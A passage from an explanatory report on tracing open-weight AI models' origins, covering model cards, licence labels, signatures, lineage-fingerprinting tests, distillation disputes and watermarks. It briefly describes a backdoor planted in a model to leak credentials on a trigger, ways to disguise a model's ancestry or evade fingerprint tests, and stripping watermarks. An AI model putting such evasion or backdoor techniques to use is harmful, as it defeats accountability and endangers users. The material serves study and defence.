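The table shows how many Hugging Face models have each type of record. Laufer and colleagues counted the model cards. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted the base-model and dataset fields as of August 2025. The licence figure comes from an earlier study that *Don't Trust the Label* cites.

| Record | Who fills it in | Who checks it | Share of models |
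|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The uploader or their training software | Nobody routinely | 67% |
| Base-model field | The uploader or their training software | Nobody routinely | 29.6% |
| Licence field | The uploader | Nobody routinely | About 35% |
| Training-dataset field | The uploader or their training software | Nobody routinely | 7.1% |
| EU training-data summary | The provider | The AI Office, if it asks | No count |
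| Bill of materials | The firm selling the product | Customers or auditors, if they ask | No count |

### How much the cards reveal

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found model cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, and 85% had an explicit licence. It found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related words in its card. The cards seldom disclose distillation, which is part of what the paper calls "hidden heritage", and the base-model field doesn't cover it.

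Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Automatic text can include information that a person might leave out. Hugging Face's training software, for example, writes a card naming the model that training started from. But it can only copy the name it was given, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) points out that such entries often match no public model. If someone loaded Llama 2 from a folder on their own computer, the record might contain only the folder's name.

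When a model card's base-model field is empty, the card's text may still identify the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases in which the base model was known but the labelled fields were missing. A simple program that extracted model names from each card's text found the right base model in 54.3% of cases. The rate is probably lower for models whose uploaders never declared a base model.

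Even experts cannot always identify a model's parent from its published record. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026), experts checked the evidence of parentage in 200 records and found that it pointed to one clear parent in 28% of them and to a usable family in 79%. The check was meant to calibrate the paper's categories, so the percentages may not hold for the whole hub. Knowing that a model belongs to the Llama family would lead a regulator to Meta, but the regulator would need the exact parent to find a hobbyist whose modified version the model was built on.

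Developers also make false claims about origins. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts how outsiders showed in June 2024 that the Llama3-V project had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In 2025 an anonymous group argued from similarities in the weights that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it, and the group's analysis later disappeared from the web. A model card could not have settled that dispute because its author was one of the parties.

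### Licence labels and what they leave out

A licence can help trace a model because it often requires people to pass on the rights holder's name. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT allow almost any use, provided that redistributors keep the licence text and any copyright notice.

The *Permissive-Washing* audit checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among 1,015 datasets, the figure was 96.5%. Anyone can find the text of Apache 2.0 online, but leaving it out makes the legal permission uncertain. The lack of names is a bigger problem for tracing, as only 4.8% of the models had a copyright notice identifying a rights holder. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 leading organisations, only 7 had both the licence text and a notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both, because GitHub users usually put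 a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users mostly just fill in a field.

Wrong labels are a separate problem, and the best-known figures on them cover only datasets. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets back to their creators. Over 70% had no specified licence on the popular hosting sites. Of the Hugging Face licence labels they analysed, 66% gave a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author intended, often a looser one.

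For models, the closest evidence is how licence labels change between generations. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that the child had a different licence in 15% of them, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence most often changes to Apache 2.0 or MIT. It bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. If the second user had put an Apache label on the compressed Llama 2, the firm would have missed Meta's restrictions and a strong clue that the file came from Meta.

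*Don't Trust the Label* traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. Permissive terms survived from end to end in 95.1% of cases, while no category of stricter terms survived in more than 7%. The 95.1% is weak evidence that developers took care to preserve the terms, since software developers tend to choose permissive licences anyway and many labels probably match by coincidence.

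The popular search component all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, has an Apache label, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have terms that require derivatives to keep the same licence. Lawyers disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so the label may be lawful, but a firm could not learn of the question from the label alone. Both 2026 audits cover only models whose makers declared their training data, and nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse.

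### What a signature proves

Uploaders can make a record harder to tamper with by signing it cryptographically. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA issued joint guidance for companies that use open-weight models, announced for Microsoft in Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance is that companies should confirm a file's origin before they test its behaviour, and record an unsigned model as an open risk. Testing alone can miss hidden behaviour. Using a public dataset and a rented graphics card, the security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an Alibaba model that made it hand over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger.

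Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the usual method of signing a model. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher also has a private key and a matching public key. A program combines the manifest with the private key to produce a signature, which the publisher posts as a separate file.

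Someone who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest, then uses the public key to check the manifest's signature. If anyone has altered a single weight, the hash of that file no longer matches. An attacker could write a new manifest but could not sign it without the private key.

The downloader still has to know whose key it is. A company can get a certificate from an authority that vouches for the company's identity. Sigstore, a free service, instead lets the signer log in with an account such as an e-mail address. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore then issues a certificate tying the key to that identity and enters the signature in a public log. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a specific IBM address. The OMS standard also accepts self-signed certificates, in which signers vouch for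 themselves.

A valid signature proves that a model file has not changed since someone signed it with a particular key. It doesn't prove how the model was made or that the model card is true. An attacker could sign a backdoored copy of a Qwen model with their own key, and the signature check would succeed. The check protects a firm from this only if Alibaba has signed the original and the firm accepts only Alibaba's key.

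Accepting only files signed by the original maker would rule out most of the models small developers use. Alibaba's signature on its original Qwen files could not cover any of the thousands of GGUF conversions that strangers have posted, because their hashes differ. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses this problem. Whoever converts a model could sign the converted file and include the hash of the file they started from. Anyone with the same program and settings could then usually repeat the conversion and check whether the result is identical. A match would be much stronger evidence than the signature. Fine-tuning is harder to check, because repeating it would require the original training data and would probably not reproduce exactly the same numbers.

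Maruseac and colleagues plan to let signers include details such as training data sources and hardware, and a draft internet standard by Sharif covers training data and quantised weights. Signed details would still be only the signer's claims, but signing would stop anyone else from altering them later and make it hard for the signer to deny having made them.

Signatures help only people who check them. NVIDIA signs each model version in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual.

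### Custom licences and attempts at repair

Many companies write their own licences for models, which makes the licence field less useful. *Don't Trust the Label* found 765 different licence labels, of which 495 matched no recognised licence. Software cannot interpret those, and Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that the use restrictions in custom licences are often elaborate and hard to interpret. Developers who can't satisfy the terms may relabel their own work as permissive. That would explain why 314 of 321 licensed applications built on StarCoder, a code-writing model, dropped its terms, which forbid certain uses.

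Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy that the model cards don't mention. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting use, so the policy may not bind anyone.

A custom licence can also make a model's origin clearer. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 3 to begin the new model's name with "Llama 3". When distributors comply, the name shows the model's origin more visibly than any tag. Standard permissive licences have no such rule.

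The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, released the OpenMDW 1.1 licence on 28 May 2026 after working with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. Apache 2.0 depends largely on copyright, and courts may decide that copyright doesn't protect weights. OpenMDW therefore grants patent, database and trade-secret rights as well, and covers everything the publisher releases under one licence. NVIDIA has adopted it in place of its own terms. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer it to Apache 2.0.

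OpenMDW could reduce the number of unreadable labels and the need to replace them. But it doesn't require a publisher to name the base model, and the hobbyist could not use it to avoid Llama 2's terms. It requires little beyond attribution, which applications rarely provide. In the *Permissive-Washing* audit, even when a model had a proper copyright notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications preserved it.

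On 2 June the G7 countries' digital ministers published a framework that replaces the choice between "open" and "closed" with four tiers. It is partly meant to stop companies from calling a model open source while withholding its data or code. Stephen O'Grady of the research firm RedMonk examined 68 models in May and found that 40 were not closed. Half of those were "open weights" and half were "weights available", a label for models with more restrictive terms. None qualified as open-source AI, with or without open data. The tiers describe how much a publisher shared, so the firm could learn from them that nobody had published Llama 2's training data, but not that its own file came from Llama 2.

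### Why would a pseudonymous uploader keep honest records?

Uploaders tend to name the parent model when its name attracts users. The maker of Qwythos-9B advertised that it was trained on Claude output, despite the usual bans on such training. Anyone who shares an adapter normally has to name its base model anyway. Uploaders have a motive to hide the parent when they want credit for someone else's work, as in the Llama3-V case, or want to avoid a restrictive licence.

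Careful records don't seem to make a model more popular, judging by the 500 most downloaded models. Business customers might reward them if they followed the advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA and asked for signed models. A hobbyist could sign models without giving a legal name. Using one key for every upload would build a reputation under a pseudonym, but it would also let investigators see which files came from the same person. Signing through Sigstore would leave an account that investigators could ask about, though possibly a throwaway one.

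Hubs could make it easier to trace a model's origin. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face display the licences of a model's ancestors and warn when they conflict. On its own, this would penalise honest uploaders, because a model with an empty base-model field would never trigger a warning. Hugging Face could avoid this by marking models of undeclared origin just as prominently. NVIDIA may soon make that decision, as it is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*.

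Even if a model hub required uploaders to fill in the base-model field, a hobbyist could enter the wrong model as easily as the right one, and someone would have to compare the weights to detect the error.

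## Can tests on a model reveal which model it was built from?

Tests can usually reveal which family a model belongs to, and an investigator who has the files of two models can show with near certainty that they share a base. Finding the exact parent is harder, and it is impossible without the parent's file to compare against. Tests that use only a model's answers work well for checking a single suspected model, but when investigators use them to search a whole hub for members of a small family, most of the matches can be false.

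The choice of test depends on what the investigator can access. In the household-app example, the regulator could demand the model file from the firm and compare its weights with those of Llama 2. If the firm rented its model from a hosting company, the regulator might only be able to send questions to the app. Some services return the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and others return only the text.

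### Comparing the weights

The simplest test compares the weights at the same positions in two model files, usually by cosine similarity. This measure treats each file as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight and measures the angle between the arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that a model and its derivative usually score close to 1. Llama 2 7B scores only 0.089 against OpenLLaMA, a model with the same structure that other researchers trained independently. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury found that this comparison perfectly separated descendants from other models in both of their benchmarks, provided nobody had disguised the files.

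Someone can disguise a model's origin because many different files can give exactly the same answers. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so rearranging them doesn't have to change what the model calculates. When Thakur and Khoury rearranged the units in fine-tuned versions of four public models, the simple comparison lost more than 93% of its signal each time.

Their own test doesn't depend on the order of the internal units. A language model processes text in a stack of blocks, each of which receives a list of d numbers, calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In each block, a matrix W_in turns the d numbers into a longer list of internal units, and a second matrix, W_out, turns those back into d numbers. The product M = W_out × W_in has d rows and d columns. Each entry of M is a sum over all the internal units, so reordering them doesn't change M.

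Training gives models of this kind an unusually strong diagonal in M, which makes unrelated models look alike. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test uses cosine similarity to compare R for each block in one model with R for the matching block in the other, then averages the results over all blocks. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, so each comparison covers about 16.8 million entries, and independently trained models have practically no chance of matching by accident.

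Thakur and Khoury score the reference model against several models they know to be independent and use the highest score as the threshold. Any suspect that scores above it counts as related. For Llama 2 7B, they used seven independent models with the same number and size of layers. If the suspect were also independent, it would be as likely as any of the seven to have the highest score, so the method formally guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most one in eight. The actual scores are much stronger evidence than this guarantee suggests.

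| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Llama 2 with much more training, mostly on code | 0.336 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | 0.0004 |
| Six other models | Independent | Between −0.00005 and 0.00002 |

The most useful case for regulators is CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens. That is three-quarters of the amount at which the EU's one-third rule would make an outside modifier the provider. CodeLlama still scored more than 800 times higher than the closest unrelated model. Tests should therefore be able to reveal the ancestry of nearly every modified model whose maker the rule exempts, unless someone has deliberately hidden it.

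Thakur and Khoury also trained small language models of about 30 million parameters, so they knew for certain which models were related. They fine-tuned some, quantised others to 8 or 6 bits, and deleted up to 70% of the weights in others. Among 45 test pairs, related pairs scored at least 0.855 and unrelated pairs at most 0.004. The second user in the household-app example stored Llama 2 at 4 bits, which is coarser than any quantisation in this benchmark. In a separate benchmark, very small networks that don't process language remained recognisable even when each weight could take only 16 values, as in a 4-bit file.

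The method compares only models with the same number of blocks and the same d. A merged model gets a partial score, which does not show which parts came from which source model. A determined developer may also be able to lower the score. In one attack on the very small networks, the model lost 12% of its performance when the attack pushed the score reliably below the threshold, but Thakur and Khoury do not claim that other attacks would reduce performance as much.

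Chen and colleagues compare two other properties of each weight matrix, its main directions and its singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along those directions. Together the two revealed finer differences even among models with a shared base. The directions probably matter a great deal, because when Thakur and Khoury tried a simpler test that used only singular values on their language models, it scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

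### Which of two relatives came first?

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever model the investigator puts first, so it can show that two models are related but not which one came from the other. Upload dates help, but someone may have reposted an old model under a new account. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third member of the family, called a witness, to determine which model came from the other.

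Two people might fine-tune the same parent, P, on different texts to produce models A and B. The changes from P to A and from P to B point in nearly unrelated directions, so their cosine similarity is close to 0. The changes from A to P and from A to B both include undoing A's fine-tuning, so they point in similar directions. If the two fine-tuning changes are equally large and at right angles, the cosine similarity is 0 when measured from P and 1/√2, or about 0.71, when measured from A.

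To tell which of two models is the parent, Li and colleagues calculate this cosine from each, using the same witness, and pick the model with the lower value. Across their language models, the cosine averaged 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. They tested the rule on 176 models in 16 families. It picked the right parent in 95.3% of comparisons with one witness and in 99.4% with every available witness. An older rule, which picks the model with the smaller weights overall, was right 76.9% of the time.

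The errors with a single witness came mainly from pairs in which the child had changed much less than the witness, or in which both had changed in similar ways. Nearly half of the errors involved one family, the tiny SmolLM2-135M. The test was also worse at telling a parent and child from two siblings, scoring 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from model cards and repository descriptions, so the results depend partly on the self-reported records that such tests are supposed to check.

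In the household-app example, this would show that the firm's file descends from Llama 2. To connect it to the hobbyist, the regulator would also need the hobbyist's file. Subtracting Llama 2's weights from both files would leave only the later changes. If those changes pointed in the same direction, that would be strong evidence that the firm's copy came through the hobbyist. If the hobbyist had deleted the upload and nobody had kept a copy, the tests could trace the firm's file only to Llama 2.

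### When only probabilities are available

A model gives higher probabilities to texts it has trained on, and models fine-tuned from it keep part of that increase. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues use this to rebuild models' family trees without seeing any weights (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, 2026).

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model on maths problems, and another fine-tunes the result on translations. An investigator has sample maths problems, translations and summaries, and wants to find the translation model's parent. For each candidate, the investigator calculates how much the average log-probability of each kind of sample rises or falls between the candidate and the translation model. Compared with the maths model, only translation rises. Compared with the original base, maths and translation both rise. Compared with a sibling that somebody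 fine-tuned from the maths model on summaries, translation rises and summaries fall. The candidate's score is:

score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

If each round of fine-tuning shifts its own kind of sample by 0.5 and does not shift the others, the maths model scores 0.5 and the other two candidates score 0. An algorithm called TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score.

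Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each, starting from two Llama models and one Qwen model. When they tested with the examples used in fine-tuning, TRACE-Edge found the right parent for 74% of the models. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, it found the right parent for 55.8%. Guessing that every model came directly from the base was right 31.7% of the time.

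A regulator looking into the hobbyist's model would probably be in the second situation, without the training examples, and would have less information than Ogawa and colleagues had. For their main test, they assume that the investigator knows the base model, has access to every model in the tree, and knows every type of task developers used for fine-tuning. Whenever they had the files, measuring the distance between weights recovered every link in every tree, but did not show which model in each linked pair was built from the other. An investigator who can get the file should therefore measure these distances, and use probability tests only for models on somebody else's server.

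*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses general knowledge questions instead of training examples. It gives each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and records the 20 most likely next tokens for each. For each prompt, it divides the number of tokens that two models share by the number of different tokens in their combined lists. If two lists of 20 share 12 tokens, they contain 28 different ones, so the score is 12/28, or 0.43. The models' similarity is the average score over all the prompts. The main version takes its lists from near the model's last layer, so it needs the model file, but a version that used only the five most likely output tokens worked almost as well.

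Wu and colleagues rank the candidates by similarity, without a fixed threshold, and treat the closest as leads. They tested this on five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its larger R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four. For the one model whose base ranked first, the test correctly placed a Qwen model specialised in maths above the general model that a search by size and vocabulary would have suggested.

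Two models can score as highly similar even if neither was built from the other. Unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.22, and three fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 with their base models. Three pairs that the same organisation had trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, although the models in each pair shared no weights. An investigator who took 0.48 as proof of descent could wrongly accuse a developer who had only used the same public dataset.

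TokenPrint scores also barely separate a compressed copy of a model from a close relative. The 4-bit versions of two models scored 0.82 and 0.85 against their originals, while Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version scored 0.81, the highest score between two different models. With scores this close, a regulator could not use the test to find out whether the second user had only quantised the hobbyist's model or had also changed it.

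### When only the answers are available

The strongest tests that use a model's answers rely on carefully chosen prompts. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for prompts on which the base model is almost evenly split between two words but gives one a slightly higher probability. Which word it favors is largely arbitrary, so an unrelated model may well favor the other, but a derivative usually keeps the base model's preference. About 300 of these prompts make up a fingerprint.

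The statistic is the share of prompts on which the same word is more likely in both the suspect model and the base model. If the service returns probabilities, the investigator can see directly which word is more likely. If it returns only text, Hu and colleagues send each prompt 100 times and count which word appears more often. To set a threshold, they run the prompts on unrelated models and add a chosen number of standard deviations to those models' average rate of agreement with the base. For example, if unrelated models agreed with the base on 50% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a threshold three standard deviations above the average would be 59%.

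Hu and colleagues tested their method on 463 fine-tuned models and 230 quantised ones made from five bases. Depending on the base and the type of change, it detected between 87.5% and 96.7% of derivatives with access to the models' output probabilities, and between 81.2% and 98.4% with access only to their answers. The false alarm rate never exceeded 1.5%. When they tried TRAP, an earlier answers-only test, with Llama 3 8B, it wrongly flagged at least half the unrelated models. Most of the derivatives that their own method missed had lost a lot of general ability, probably because the changes had damaged them.

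The quantised models were all GGUF files, the kind that thousands of users post on Hugging Face. Finding the prompts for one base model takes about 60 hours on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but investigators have to do it only once. Checking a suspect model's answers then takes about 28 minutes. The prompts have to stay secret because, in a trial, developers who knew them could train a model to avoid detection, while those who knew only the general method nearly always failed.

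A simpler approach compares the models' next words on a large number of ordinary prompts. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena published such a test in 2025. When Li and colleagues tried it on their own collection, it found 146 of 160 descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons with unrelated bases. *Stemma* (2026) reduces each answer to one of a fixed set of options, so that differences in wording don't matter, and checks whether the suspect model divides inputs among the options the same way the base does. *Stemma* reports that this method separates related from unrelated models more consistently than existing methods.

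Answers-only tests examine whichever model is behind the app on the day of the test. A firm can switch models between the incident and the investigation, or send different questions to different models, so a test could correctly identify a model that had no part in the incident. The household-app regulator would also need to get past any instructions the firm had added, since an app told to answer only household questions may refuse to finish a sentence about Bhutan.

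### From one suspect to a whole hub

A test that works well on one suspected model can fail badly when used to search a large collection. Suppose a regulator runs a test on all 2.96 million models that Hugging Face hosted in August 2026, and the test detects 95% of a base model's derivatives but wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. These rates are illustrative, and the detection rate is slightly better than most of Hu and colleagues' answers-only results.

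The Qwen family has 151,448 derivatives, according to Hugging Face's report as quoted by Constellation Research. The test would correctly flag about 143,900 of them and wrongly flag 1% of the other 2.81 million models, or about 28,100, so about 84% of the flags would be right. For a base with only 100 derivatives, the test would correctly flag 95 models and wrongly flag about 29,600. Only 0.3% of the flags would be right, and the regulator would have to investigate more than 300 models for every real derivative it found.

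The table adds the rates that Li and colleagues measured for the test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena.

| Derivatives on the hub | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151,448 | 95% | 1% | 143,876 | 28,086 | 84% |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 95 | 29,599 | 0.3% |
| 151,448 | 91.25% | 1 in 2,400 | 138,196 | 1,170 | 99% |
| 100 | 91.25% | 1 in 2,400 | 91 | 1,233 | 7% |

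Reducing false alarms helps far more than improving detection, but measuring a very low false-alarm rate takes a very large trial. One false alarm in 2,400 comparisons could occur even if the true rate were several times higher. The comparisons also covered only 16 families of fairly well-known models, while the hub has many student experiments, merges and models trained on the same public data.

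Investigators can make a test's flags more reliable by narrowing the search first. Suppose a base model has 100 derivatives, and only 2,000 models on the hub, including those derivatives, share its structure. A test with 95% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 95 derivatives and 19 other models, so 83% of the flags would be right. A second test on the flagged models also helps, though less than if the two tests' errors were independent, since shared training data could cause false alarms in both. When only a few hundred models remain, the best second test is to download the files and compare the weights.

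The regulator in the household-app example is in a much better position, with one file from a known firm and some reason to suspect Llama 2, such as the number and size of the model's layers. The base rate is less of a problem there, because perhaps half of all models with that structure descend from Llama 2, rather than one in 30,000.

### Why distillation leaves no ancestry in the weights

Distillation does not copy the teacher's weights into the student. The student's weights start as random values or come from another base model, and training adjusts them so that its answers resemble the teacher's. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students agreed with their teachers more often after training, but they scored 0.002 on shared ancestry, about the same as unrelated models.

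If a developer trains an existing model on another model's output, a lineage test will identify the existing model but miss the one that produced the output. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B would match Qwen and show no link to R1. A regulator who tested Qwythos-9B would learn which base model its developer used, but nothing about the Claude models whose output it was trained on.

Tests on a model's answers can pick up some of the teacher's influence, as Ko and colleagues' attribution system did. In TokenPrint, the closest match for one of DeepSeek's distilled models was another model with the same teacher but a different Qwen base. But these tests cannot show how the model acquired the teacher's style. Developers collect training text from the internet, which now contains a great deal of AI output, so a model could resemble Claude without its developer ever querying Claude.

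### How real disputes were settled

The evidence in public disputes over copied models has mostly been odd details and admissions. In the Llama3-V case of June 2024, the most striking evidence was a rare skill. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM had trained their model on unpublished scans to read characters on ancient bamboo slips. Llama3-V could read them too, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. The bamboo slips worked much like Hu and colleagues' secret prompts, except that anyone could understand the result. Two of Llama3-V's three makers apologised and withdrew the model.

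The 2025 dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE did not end that way. The anonymous accusers calculated how widely the weights in each layer's matrices spread around their average, and found that the pattern across layers had a correlation of 0.927 with the pattern in Qwen2.5-14B. This comparison reduces millions of weights to one number per matrix, and similar training methods might produce similar patterns. Huawei said it had trained the model itself on its own chips. Thakur and Khoury's test would not apply directly, because Pangu divides much of each layer into many separate sub-networks and the Qwen model does not. A convincing answer would need a method that handles this difference, and scores for many unrelated pairs of models to show how unusual the match is.

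In 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company, which then confirmed the model's origin. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff had also found that Composer 2 used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An identical tokenizer is only a clue, since a developer can reuse one without the weights, so it took Cursor's admission to establish the lineage. Moonshot's account confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

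Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If that is right, Cursor would have used three times as much compute as Moonshot. That is nine times the EU's threshold for treating a modifier as the provider, which is one-third of the original model's compute. Outsiders could not have calculated Cursor's share of the compute from Composer 2's answers, and they had no weights to examine.

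The distillation disputes depend on a different kind of evidence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed the exchanges to the three companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and other signs of shared infrastructure, not by testing the companies' models. In Moonshot's case, some of the details matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting and could compare the timing with MiniMax's published product plans.

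Such records can be good evidence of who collected the answers, but they are weaker evidence of what those companies did with the answers, and only Anthropic and the partners it shared data with could check the records. Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, notes that OpenAI had made similar allegations to a US congressional committee earlier that month. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, as reported by Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes researchers who pointed out that nobody had produced evidence for this. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, but comparing them with Claude's would not settle the question even if Anthropic allowed it, because distillation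 does not copy weights.

Anthropic later went further, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg. It said that Moonshot had secretly passed users' questions to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, presented the answers as Kimi's own and then trained on them. One batch contained nearly 300,000 requests. If that is true, anyone who tested the Kimi chatbot through its answers may sometimes have been testing Claude, and might have concluded that the two models were related. China's commerce ministry had earlier said that such accusations had no factual or legal basis.

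On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI had linked related activity to more than 15,000 users, and the core group to people connected with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Later reports, which relied on anonymous sources, said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also trained on answers from GPT-6 Astra. No independent party has published the server logs, account records or training data that could confirm any of these campaigns. A court or regulator could try to settle the matter by comparing the American companies' logs with the Chinese companies' training data, if it could get both.

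## Can harmful content be traced to a model and a person?

Investigators can sometimes trace harmful content to a model, if the maker built a watermark into its output and nobody has removed it by further training. That rarely leads them to a person. In the best-known cases against people who make or sell fake sexual images, the names came from payments, company registers, platform reports and the suspects' own messages.

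Lineage tests start from a suspected model, but an investigator tracing harmful content may have only a scam email or a fake nude. Ko and colleagues' attribution system can tentatively identify a model family from writing style. A watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's maker places in the output, can give a much firmer answer.

### How a text watermark works

The best-known watermarking method, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, changes how a program picks each next token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program then uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a "green list", for example a quarter of the vocabulary, and adds 2 to the score of each green token before turning the scores into probabilities. The list changes at each position.

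A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's odds by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" are equally likely and only "large" is green, the program picks "large" 88% of the time. If the model already gives the next token a 99.9% probability, the bonus changes almost nothing. The watermark is therefore strong in flowing prose and weak in short factual answers and computer code.

Anyone with the key can check a text without running the model. The detector works out the green list for each position, counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens, and calculates:

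z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text of that length with 90 green tokens has a z of 6.5, and far fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score that high. A 100-token text with the same proportion of green tokens has a z of only 4.6.

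Watermarking text by giving certain tokens a bonus works for closed models because the owner runs the program that picks the tokens. The bonus is not in the weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Image generators had the same problem. The script released with the first public version of Stable Diffusion in 2022 added a watermark to each finished picture, and users could delete the line of code that did this.

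### Putting the mark in the weights

A developer can instead train a model to produce watermarked text by itself, for example by distilling it from a watermarked teacher. The student learns to favour the same tokens, and the original detector works on its output.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid retraining the model. At each step a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, and its last matrix, U, turns that list into a score for every token. They add a correction to U so that the green bonus is already in the scores:

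ΔW = G × S × P

P rearranges the list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. S uses the result to choose among a fixed set of green lists, and G adds the bonus to the tokens on the chosen list. A reworded sentence tends to get the same list as the original, so the mark survives much paraphrasing. After another model rewrote marked texts from Llama 2 7B, the detector found 91% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts.

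For each token, the detector divides the probability under the marked model by the probability under the original, then takes the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 0.30 under the marked model and 0.20 under the original gives a value of 0.41. The detector averages these values over the text.

The developer must therefore keep the original U secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and remove the mark. This rules out models whose unmarked weights are already public, including Llama 2, which Bakshi and colleagues used only as a test case. Their score also has no fixed false-alarm rate, because its usual value on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text. An expert witness therefore couldn't give a court the odds of a false match, as they could with the green-list count.

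For images, the mark is usually added by the decoder. Many image generators first produce a small, compressed version of a picture, which a part of the model called the decoder expands to full size. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes how to fine-tune the decoder so that every picture carries a fixed message of ones and zeros. Training rewards the decoder when a second program, the extractor, reads the message correctly, and penalises it when the picture looks different from the one the original decoder would have made. The fine-tuning takes fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics card.

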